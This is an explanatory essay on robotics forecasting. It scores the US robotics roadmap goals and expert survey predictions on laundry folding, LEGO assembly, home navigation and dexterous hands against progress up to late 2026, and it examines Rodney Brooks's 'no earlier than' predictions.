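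On 18 March 2018, two days before the five years were up, an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking away. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

### Scoring the goals already due

The roadmap sets no pass marks, so these scores are judgements.

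| Goal | When due | Late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of objects in clutter (2018) | Partly met | Met | A standard detector in 2018 covered 80 everyday kinds. Current ones accept almost any short phrase, though they still confuse similar objects |
| Simple laboratory tasks (2018) | Met | Met | Laboratory robots had moved known objects and opened cabinets |
| Simple hands (2018) | Met | Met | Hands with few motors, whose fingers wrap around an object, were already on sale |
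| Driving in well-marked towns (2018) | Unmet | Partly met | Nearly all test cars still had safety drivers in 2018. Waymo's cars now have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but only in areas it has mapped |
| Human activity (2023) | Partly met | Partly met | Driverless cars tracked pedestrians, but robots still cooperate poorly with moving people |
| Stairs, obstructions and recovery (2023) | Partly met | Partly met | Legged robots climbed stairs, but household manipulation was unreliable in 2023 and still is |
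| Hands with ten or more joints (2023) | Met | Met | OpenAI's robot hand was turning a block in its fingers by 2018 |
| Driving in any city (2023) | Partly met | Partly met | Driverless taxis served parts of a few cities in 2023. They now serve more, but not every city or road |

The hand goals score better than the driving goals, yet Christensen thought in 2016 that driving was ahead of expectations and dexterous grippers were behind, according to Xconomy's *New U.S. “Roadmap” Lays Out Routes to Accelerate Robotic Technologies* (2016). The scores depend on how hard the goals were as well as on how fast the technology improved. "Limited dexterous manipulation" is a low standard, which OpenAI's hand met in 2019 even though it solved a Rubik's cube in only 20% of its attempts. Driving in "any modern town" is a very high standard, because a car that drives perfectly in 50 towns and fails in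 the next has not met it.

The scores for the perception goals also depend on how the goals are interpreted. "Hundreds of objects" could mean hundreds of particular objects the robot has already photographed, or hundreds of kinds of object, whatever their shape. Recognising kinds is much harder, and robots could not do it well until open-vocabulary networks arrived in the 2020s. The human-activity goal would count as met if a single successful demonstration were enough, which its wording allows.

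Robots had met none of the 2028 goals by December 2026, 15 months before they fall due. The perception goal is probably the closest to being met. Robots can already search unfamiliar homes for things named in ordinary words and remember what they passed on the way. But most published tests last minutes or hours, so there is little evidence about whether robots can work for long periods while adapting to a changing home.

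The driving goal is partly within reach. Waymo's cars are already safer on city streets than the 2028 standard requires. But the goal covers everywhere people drive, including in extreme weather, and Waymo's cars were barred from California's freeways because of roadworks alone.

The other two goals look unlikely to be met on time. One calls for fast, collision-free work, but robots that do chores in new homes are slow and often fail. Multi-fingered hands still do badly at tasks such as closing a ziplock bag, and few have touch sensing anywhere near as dense as a human fingertip's. The hand goal is the easier of the two because it covers only objects found in factories.

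### What "possible" means

Most of the goal lists in the service chapter begin with a statement that the goals are possible "with sustained research and development". The manufacturing group offered only "examples of possible" milestones, and said that its wider vision would take 15 years "with appropriate investments". Neither group gave a probability. Missing a goal would not prove a group wrong if it had said only that the goal was possible. Contributors could also reply that the research was not sustained, and the lists give no budget against which to check that claim.

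Lack of funding would be a weak excuse for missing the goals due in 2018. The US government started the National Robotics Initiative in 2011 and funded 61 projects in its first year with more than $40 million. Estimates of the total by 2016 range from $150 million, given by Christensen, Okamura and colleagues, to $400 million, which Christensen told Xconomy. The higher figure may include more programmes. Companies spent billions of dollars more on driverless cars. The excuse is a little better for the 2028 goals, since the 2024 edition reports that the government has ended the initiative, but private companies have put large sums into robots and the AI models that run them.

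The vague wording of the perception goals was partly a choice, since the manufacturing chapter sets measurable goals for other things. Engineers were to be able to set up a basic assembly line for a new product in under 24 hours by 2018, in one eight-hour shift by 2023 and in one hour by 2028. The perception goals could have named a set of objects, a success rate and a time limit, but they rely on words such as "robust" and "wide variety". The hand goals are also vague and don't specify how to measure what a hand can do. *Robotic Hand Technologies and Performance Benchmarking*, from the US standards institute NIST, quotes the hand goals and covers ways of measuring this.

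The roadmap's contributors also had a stake in the result. According to Robohub's *Capitol Hill event welcomes revised robotics roadmap* (2013), the first edition inspired the National Robotics Initiative, and many contributors worked at universities that such programmes fund. They launched the 2013 edition before a group of members of Congress interested in robotics, and released the 2016 edition just before a presidential election. The National Robotics Initiative has since ended, and the 2024 edition calls for a similar programme.

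This gave contributors a reason to make the goals look close enough to be worth funding, but also to be frank about what robots could not yet do, because solved problems don't attract research money. In their 2016 review, for example, Christensen, Okamura and colleagues warned that many apparently mature robots worked only under tight constraints and were "at best 'demos'". The funding interest is therefore more reason to doubt the dates than the descriptions of the problems.

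### How the goals and dates moved

The first edition also had goals for 5, 10 and 15 years, covering manufacturing, healthcare and service robots. Its launch notice, CRA's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2009), predicted that within a decade or two (by 2029 at the latest) robots would affect daily life at least as much as the internet had. In 2024 the contributors expected robots to become as common as computers within the next decade, or by about 2034.

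The planning goals in the first edition, from 2009, concentrated on robots in highly unstructured places, but the 2013 contributors found that the biggest change since then had been fleets of thousands of robots in orderly places such as warehouses. They gave much of the credit for recent progress in perception to cheap cameras that record colour and depth, such as Microsoft's Kinect, which appeared after the first edition. Now that shape was easier to measure, they wanted robots to perceive what matters for a task, such as what an object is made of, what a robot can do with it and what the people nearby are doing.

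By 2020 the concern had moved from how much robots could recognise to how often they failed. The 2020 edition acknowledged the steep fall in errors on ImageNet photographs, but considered it unacceptable for a home robot to botch 5% of its grasps, or for a driverless car to miss a person in front of it 1% of the time or react a second late. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres in a second. The edition's perception section has no dated goals. It lists open questions instead, including how a robot should look around on purpose, deal with things that were not in its training data and report how uncertain it is.

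The 2016 edition repeated the ten-year driving goal in nearly the same words, which moved the deadline from 2023 to 2026. According to Xconomy, the goal was for cars to drive in any city and on unpaved roads by then, as safely as the average human-driven car, and to reach a safe state if a sensor failed. That deadline has now passed too, and driverless cars still do not operate in every city.

The 15-year goal for hands with nearly human touch moved from 2028 to 2035. The newer version is more demanding, because it requires hands to grasp new objects at high speed and approach human reliability. Even so, the target dates for both driving and hands moved back by as many years as had passed, three for driving and seven for hands, so both goals remained as far away as before.

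The 2020 edition has one goal that was both specific and probably met on time, at least in warehouses, judging by the reliability that roboticists reported for picking robots in early 2026. The goal was that by 2025, cheap grippers with two fingers or a suction cup would lift unfamiliar, rigid, flat-sided objects out of cluttered bins almost as reliably as people, and would be in use in online retail and manufacturing. For comparison, the contributors put human speed at 500 grasp attempts an hour. The goal for 2035 is that grippers will handle any object except those with extremely awkward shapes, such as Apple's earbuds.

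### The grasp of a one-year-old

When the 2016 edition came out, UC San Diego reported Christensen as saying that the most advanced robots had the grasping abilities of a one-year-old and needed to match at least a young child. According to the review from earlier that year, industrial robots lacked the dexterity of a three-year-old playing with Lego. *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (Christensen, Amato and colleagues, 2021) still called for research to bring robots closer to the dexterity of a young child.

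Robots in 2016 were roughly comparable to a one-year-old, who can usually pick up a raisin between finger and thumb but often drops things and can barely stack two blocks. The winner of Amazon's picking contest that year failed on roughly one item in six. But a child can also pick up an object it has never seen from any floor in any house, whereas the contest items were known in advance.

The comparison with children is less useful for measuring progress since then. Robots can now turn a key in a lock and fold a T-shirt, which no one-year-old can do, but they still have trouble picking up a transparent cup. Robots don't acquire these skills in the fairly regular order that children do, so no single age describes what a robot's hands can do in 2026.

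## Expert surveys and dated predictions

For each goal in the American roadmaps, a workshop agreed on a single date. A survey collects separate answers from many researchers and so shows how much they disagree. A few people have also published dated predictions under their own names and later scored them. In 2016, machine-learning researchers expected robots to fold laundry at the speed of a shop worker by about the end of 2021, which now looks at least five years too early. Rodney Brooks's predictions from 2018 have been much more accurate, partly because he mostly predicted only that something would not happen before a given date.

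### Extrapolating from 20 years of progress

Starting in 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI specialists he met what share of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous 20 years. *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page that the forecasting research group AI Impacts added to until 2017, lists their answers, three of which concern robots or vision.

| Specialist and year | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Progress was | Years left at constant speed |
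|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping and manipulation | Under 1% | Speeding up | More than 1,980 |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early human vision processing | 5% | Slowing down | 380 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Speeding up | 380 |

The last column is a simple extrapolation. If a subfield covers a share *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same speed, the rest takes

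years left = 20(1 − f)/f

If 20 years of progress covered 5% of the distance to human-level grasping, the rest would take 20 × 0.95/0.05 = 380 years at the same rate. If it covered 1%, the rest would take 20 × 0.99/0.01 = 1,980 years, and robots would not grasp as well as people until about the year 4000.

Each figure is one person's answer to an informal question. Meese's 5% is for "early" vision, which means the first stages of sight, such as detecting edges, so it is not an estimate of how well computers recognise objects such as a kettle.

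The weakest part of the calculation is the constant speed. The page's summary says that only one specialist saw progress speeding up, but that sentence is older than much of the list, in which four did, including both roboticists. Suppose the speed doubles every *D* years, and did so during the past 20 years too. The time left is then

years left = D × log₂(1 + (1 − 2^(−20/D)) × (1 − f)/f)

If the speed of progress doubles every ten years, the 380-year estimate falls to 39 years and the 1,980-year estimate to 62. If the speed doubles every five years, they fall to 21 and 33. The estimates therefore depend far more on the assumed acceleration than on whether the specialist said 1% or 5%, but Hanson asked only whether progress was speeding up or slowing down, not by how much.

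Between 2014 and 2026, grasping would have covered at most another 0.6% of the distance at the rate Dollar described. In those years, robots went from a picking contest in which half the teams scored nothing to warehouse systems that succeed more than 99% of the time. Progress probably sped up a great deal, and most of the distance probably lies in skills that warehouses don't need, such as feeling for a pen at the bottom of a bag.

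The same method gives a very different answer with different respondents. In 2023 AI Impacts asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human level their area had covered since they started working in it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, extrapolated from each answer at constant speed and got a median of 19 years to human level. The typical respondent had worked in the area for only five years. For someone with that much experience, an answer of 21% would give 19 years and imply progress about 17 times as fast as Meese and Legault reported. Many respondents had entered the field during its fastest period, and 60% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time there, while 17% said the first half.

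### Laundry by 2021, LEGO by 2026

AI Impacts also asked about particular tasks, which are much easier to check than "human level". It invited researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports 352 replies to the first survey, 21% of those invited. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 738 replies (17%), and the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which drew on more conferences, had 2,778 (15%).

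In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), each respondent estimated when four tasks, picked at random from a longer list, would be "feasible". This meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task in less than a year if it chose to. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of feasibility reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The dates and chances below are the median answers for two physical tasks and two visual ones.

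| Task | Even chance by (first half) | Chance by 2026 (second half) | Done by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing shop employee | Late 2021 | 55% | No |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with non-specialised robot hardware | 2026 | 57.5% | No |
| Recognise a new object in real scenes after one labelled picture, as well as a typical person | 2024 | 25% | Not clearly |
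| Turn a short video of a scene into a 3D model that gives a realistic video from a very different angle | 2026 | 50% | Largely, for whatever the first video showed |

The answers depended on how AI Impacts asked the question. For laundry, people asked how many years it would take to reach a 90% chance said ten, while people asked for the chance within ten years said 55%, though both answers refer to 2026. In most of the survey, asking for a chance produced later forecasts, but for LEGO the two versions nearly agreed. As few as 24 people considered some tasks, or about a dozen for each version of the question.

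*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a separate survey from 2019, whose respondents seemed more optimistic about LEGO than those of 2016. However, some of its groups were tiny. In one, only four people answered the LEGO question, with a median of 7.5 years, or about 2027. The 2023 survey had around 250 estimates for each task, and its respondents gave both laundry and LEGO at least an even chance by 2033. The date for laundry had therefore slipped by at least two years since 2016, and possibly by more than ten. Grace and colleagues compared the dates for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later.

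OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Respondents' forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. But in an earlier version of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that the typical answers for laundry and LEGO changed by less than a year, which could easily be chance. Respondents apparently did not think ChatGPT had brought robots much closer.

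Their answers about jobs follow a similar pattern. They expected machines to replace surgeons, shop assistants and truck drivers later than respondents in 2016 had, but to replace AI researchers earlier. The survey added the task of installing the electrical wiring in a new home, given the information a person would get. Respondents put that 17 years away, in 2040.

The survey gives two very different dates for what sounds like the same achievement. People AI Impacts asked about every task gave 2047, while those asked about every occupation gave 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the word "occupation" may make people think of physical work, while "task" may not. If so, the 2047 date, which gets much more attention, may not cover robots at all.

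### Have robots done the tasks as worded?

Robots can fold laundry, but not at the required speed. DYNA's robot took about 100 seconds on average to fold a napkin, while a person needs only a few. Physical Intelligence's robot was even further from a shop worker's standard on items such as jeans, where it was slow and failed a quarter of the time.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which looks back at the 2016 forecasts, marks the laundry and LEGO tasks as not yet achieved, but it describes the laundry task as folding "as well as the best humans". The survey required only the quality of a median employee, but it also set a standard for speed. A robot that folds very well but too slowly would fail the survey's test, though it might pass Asterisk's version.

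Assembling LEGO demands more of a robot's vision than handling laundry, because the robot has to read pictures that show where each piece goes, find a piece a few millimetres wide in a heap, and line it up precisely. A camera in the finger, as in the *Eye-in-Finger* experiment, would help with alignment but may not count as non-specialised hardware. "Any LEGO set" also includes sets with stickers, string and thousands of pieces, so a robot that assembled only one simple model would not meet the forecast.

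Because the survey asked about feasibility, the lack of a demonstration doesn't quite prove the forecasts wrong. Some laboratory might be able to build a fast folding robot within a year but choose to work on something else. This defence is reasonable for the LEGO task, which few companies have any reason to attempt, but weak for laundry, because several companies are trying to sell folding robots and would profit from making them faster.

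Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored the 2016 task forecasts in a quickly written blog post. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers who made the forecasts scored 0.21, slightly better than always saying 50%. Most of the tasks involved only software, so the score doesn't measure how well they forecast robots.

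Averaging the answers also hides disagreement. For their main results, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve choices. These choices matter. If half the respondents were certain a task would take five years and the other half were certain it would take 50, the averaged curve would stay at 50% between those dates, and any single date taken from it would match nobody's opinion.

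The respondents were also experts in machine learning rather than robotics. Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 results with a survey by Toby Walsh, in which robotics experts gave a median of 2065 for human-level machines. The machine-learning researchers had said 2057. That gap is small, but the two groups might still disagree about a specific task such as folding a shirt.

### What a "no earlier than" date can show

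Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most have a NET ("no earlier than") date, and a few also have a BY date, the year by which he expects the event to happen. He reviewed them again in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Ability | Date set in 2018 | Brooks's view in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around almost any US home, as a laboratory demonstration | NET 2026 | Nobody has shown it |
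| The same, as an expensive product | NET 2030 | Open |
| The same, as an affordable product | NET 2035 | Open |
| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |
| Physical help for elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | NET 2028 | Correct, with no solid demonstration of even one task |
| Carrying a package from a vehicle to just inside the front door, as a laboratory demonstration | NET 2025 | No plausible demonstration |
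| The same, in regular use | NET 2028 | Correct, and it will take a lot longer |

A "no earlier than" (NET) date is wrong only if the event happens before it. "NET 2028" for care robots will be correct if they arrive in 2028, in 2128, or never. A long run of correct NET dates therefore shows that a forecaster has avoided being too pessimistic, but not that the forecaster knows when things will happen. Moravec's dates for robots that do household chores were much easier to disprove, and they turned out to be wrong. Brooks also gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him.

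Brooks himself seems to read some of these dates as estimates of arrival. He writes that his product dates for home navigation are "in real danger" because no laboratory has demonstrated it. But slow progress can only make a NET date safer, though it does make such robots less likely to arrive soon after 2030.

Brooks's dates are more informative when other people expected the event sooner. He recalls that many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic, but he now thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall. For example, he had assumed that governments would fund research on care robots as populations aged, but they have funded less than he expected. His caution about humanoids will be informative in 2030 because others have predicted faster progress. He cites a chief executive's claim that the company's robots will be in 10% of US households, or about 13 million homes, by then. iRobot,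 which Brooks co-founded, took more than 20 years to put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and those robots have no arms.

One of Brooks's NET dates may already have failed. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo arguably offers that now. Brooks still lists the prediction as open, arguing that Waymo's cars are not truly driverless because staff can send them instructions and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. He also describes a ride that didn't end at his house, despite more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. Remote help is a real difference from what companies once promised, but Brooks's original prediction doesn't mention it, and almost any prediction can be defended by adding conditions afterwards.

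He also marked the two 2028 predictions as correct about 18 months early, reasoning that there had been no visible progress in the first eight years. Those two verdicts are strictly new forecasts, although going from no reliable demonstration to a product by the end of 2027 looks very unlikely.

The last ten yards of a delivery show why demonstrations can mislead. In 2019 a car maker and a humanoid company released a film of a robot getting out of a van and carrying a package to a house. The robot had a wide pavement, with one electric scooter in its way and three steps to climb. Seven years later, Brooks writes, robots are not much closer to doing even that in practice. Rivière and Denain rated food delivery by robot as a pilot deployment, but those robots avoid the hardest part. Someone loads them, a remote operator helps if there is a problem, and the customer comes out to fetch the food.

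### Has a robot shown that it can get around a home?

Brooks writes that there has been "no lab demonstration" of a robot that can navigate around just about any US home. He says the homes in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no one else around.

That criticism may be fair to the videos, but it doesn't apply to the research, in which robots have already worked in real homes. Gervet and colleagues' searches took place in six homes, while OK-Robot worked in ten and π0.5 in three. The *LocalNav* robot also found its way around a real apartment with a person in it.

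However, none of these tests comes close to covering "just about any US home". The robots in the first three ran on wheels and could not climb stairs. Gervet and colleagues also allowed up to 20 collisions per search, which would be unacceptable in a home with a toddler or a glass cabinet. Legged robots can climb stairs, but nobody has combined stair climbing with reliable searching in cluttered homes where people are moving around.

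Six homes were also far too few. A robot that can cope with only 61% of homes has a 5% chance of passing in all six. To show with the same confidence that it can cope with 95% of homes, a robot would have to pass in all of 59 randomly chosen homes.

Brooks is therefore right about the complete ability as he defined it, but his wording understates what robots have done in real homes. This is also the prediction in which vision matters most. Dealing with clutter, narrow gaps and the top of a staircase is mainly a vision problem, although climbing the stairs is not. If a laboratory publishes a test in several dozen ordinary homes with stairs, his claim will be out of date, but his product date of 2030 could still be correct.

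### Hands that stay "pathetic" until 2036

In March 2025, Brooks added a prediction in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that humanoids' "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He had predicted in 2018 that better hands would be generally available by 2040, which would leave about four years for that to happen.

This prediction will be hard to score because "pathetic" has no agreed meaning. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, accepts that dexterity may improve markedly in the next ten years and still be pathetic. The word "deployable" also excludes anything that works only in a laboratory. A task with a time limit would be easier to judge. For example, Brooks could have predicted that no humanoid on sale in 2036 will be able to take a match from a box and light it in seven seconds, as the woman in Johansson's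 video did.

His main reason, which follows from his argument about touch, is that companies are collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing. He is confident that both points will hold for at least ten years. He is less sure of a third point, that learning may not be the right approach at all.

He also lists 12 things people must accept if they believe the promises of the heads of humanoid companies. These include that the robots have done no practical work, grasp very slowly, depend on remote operators in live demonstrations, can't get up after a fall and run for only minutes on a battery. None of the 12 is that humanoids see badly. The closest is that they haven't shown they can handle objects they can't see, which concerns touch.

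Parts of the list are becoming outdated. Humanoids did practical work in trials at Siemens and Mercedes-Benz, which companies reported later in 2026. But those trials provide little evidence about dexterity, because moving boxes and placing brackets in trays require only a small part of what a hand can do.

Brooks has sold humanoids as well as criticised them. His earlier company, Rethink Robotics, delivered thousands of robots with a human-like upper body to factories between 2012 and 2018. He writes that a slide from one of his 1998 talks contains much the same sales pitch that humanoid companies use today. That experience gives his doubts some weight, although his current company, Robust AI, competes with humanoid makers.

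### Forecasters who expect robots sooner

In 2024, the head of AI at 1X, which makes humanoid robots, expected general-purpose robots to seem to arrive overnight, as ChatGPT had. Many AI researchers thought such robots were decades away, but he considered the hardware ready and thought research papers from the previous ten years already contained all the necessary pieces.

He argues that robots and language models face the same engineering problems. Both need ways to store and search huge amounts of data, detect when a task is beyond a model's abilities, predict the consequences of an action, and improve from experience. If so, human-level AI should arrive in software and in robots at roughly the same time.

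The results from 2026 support part of this forecast. General models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could control a robot arm with no robot training, so progress in software did carry over to robots. But the failures in the simulated humanoid test suggest that robots are still well behind. The forecast gives no date, so its timing can't be checked, and its author was recruiting engineers and helping to raise money for a company that needed people to believe it.

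Benjie Holson, who set the robot Olympics, told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away, which would be about 2032 at the earliest. He had not expected a robot to do anything useful in a human space so soon, even as a demonstration. He names reliability and safety as the biggest remaining obstacles.

Holson's comparison with driverless cars suggests a later date. He says Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024. If home robots also take 15 years to get from the late-2025 demonstrations to a product, they will arrive in about 2040. His forecast of "at least six" years is also a "no earlier than" forecast, so arrival in 2040 would not contradict it.

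The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a large panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with good forecasting records. One question describes three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI in the rapid scenario can match or surpass the best humans at both physical and mental tasks, while in the slow scenario it is only a capable assistant.

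Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was closest to reality and 28% to choose the slow one, leaving about half for the middle scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, this time about the timing of the rapid scenario (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

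These figures are a poor guide to robots because each scenario combines robots with everything else. If software outperforms every programmer in 2030 but robots still can't handle plates reliably, panellists will have to decide which matters more. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher, so no scenario fits someone who expects no useful home robot by 2030. The institute has also asked the panel about robotics separately, which avoids this problem.

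### How much they put down to vision

None of these forecasters quantifies how much of the remaining work is vision, but their reasons show roughly how important they think it is.

| Forecaster | What is still missing | Part played by vision | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Data on touch, safer ways to walk, research money for care robots | Large for getting around homes, small for hands | Co-founded a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots |
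| Holson | Reliability and safety | Moderate, since a new table or different lighting may make a robot fail | Works with Brooks |
| Head of AI at 1X | More data, larger models and a way to know when they are out of their depth | Not separate, because one network both sees and moves | Worked for a humanoid maker |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Not part of the scenario question | Not stated | Includes people from the AI industry |
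| AI Impacts' respondents | Not asked about robots in particular | Not stated | Mostly academics in 2016, with about a fifth in industry |

AI Impacts asked what had driven progress in AI as a whole. In 2022 the median respondent thought there would have been 60% less progress over the past decade if computing costs had fallen only fivefold instead of twentyfold. The median estimates were 50% less progress with half as much work on training data, 50% less with half as much progress in algorithms, and only 25% less with half as much effort by researchers. Like Moravec, the respondents attributed much of the progress to computing power, but they thought data and better methods mattered almost as much.

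Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 expected robots to fold laundry in 5.5 years. They expected software to recognise an object from a single picture in 8 years and to rebuild a scene from a video in 10. Software could rebuild scenes well by the early 2020s, but in late 2026 robots still could not fold laundry as fast as shop staff. Whether software can recognise an object from a single picture remains unsettled. On this small sample of tasks, the researchers were too cautious about one visual task and much too optimistic about one that also requires hands.
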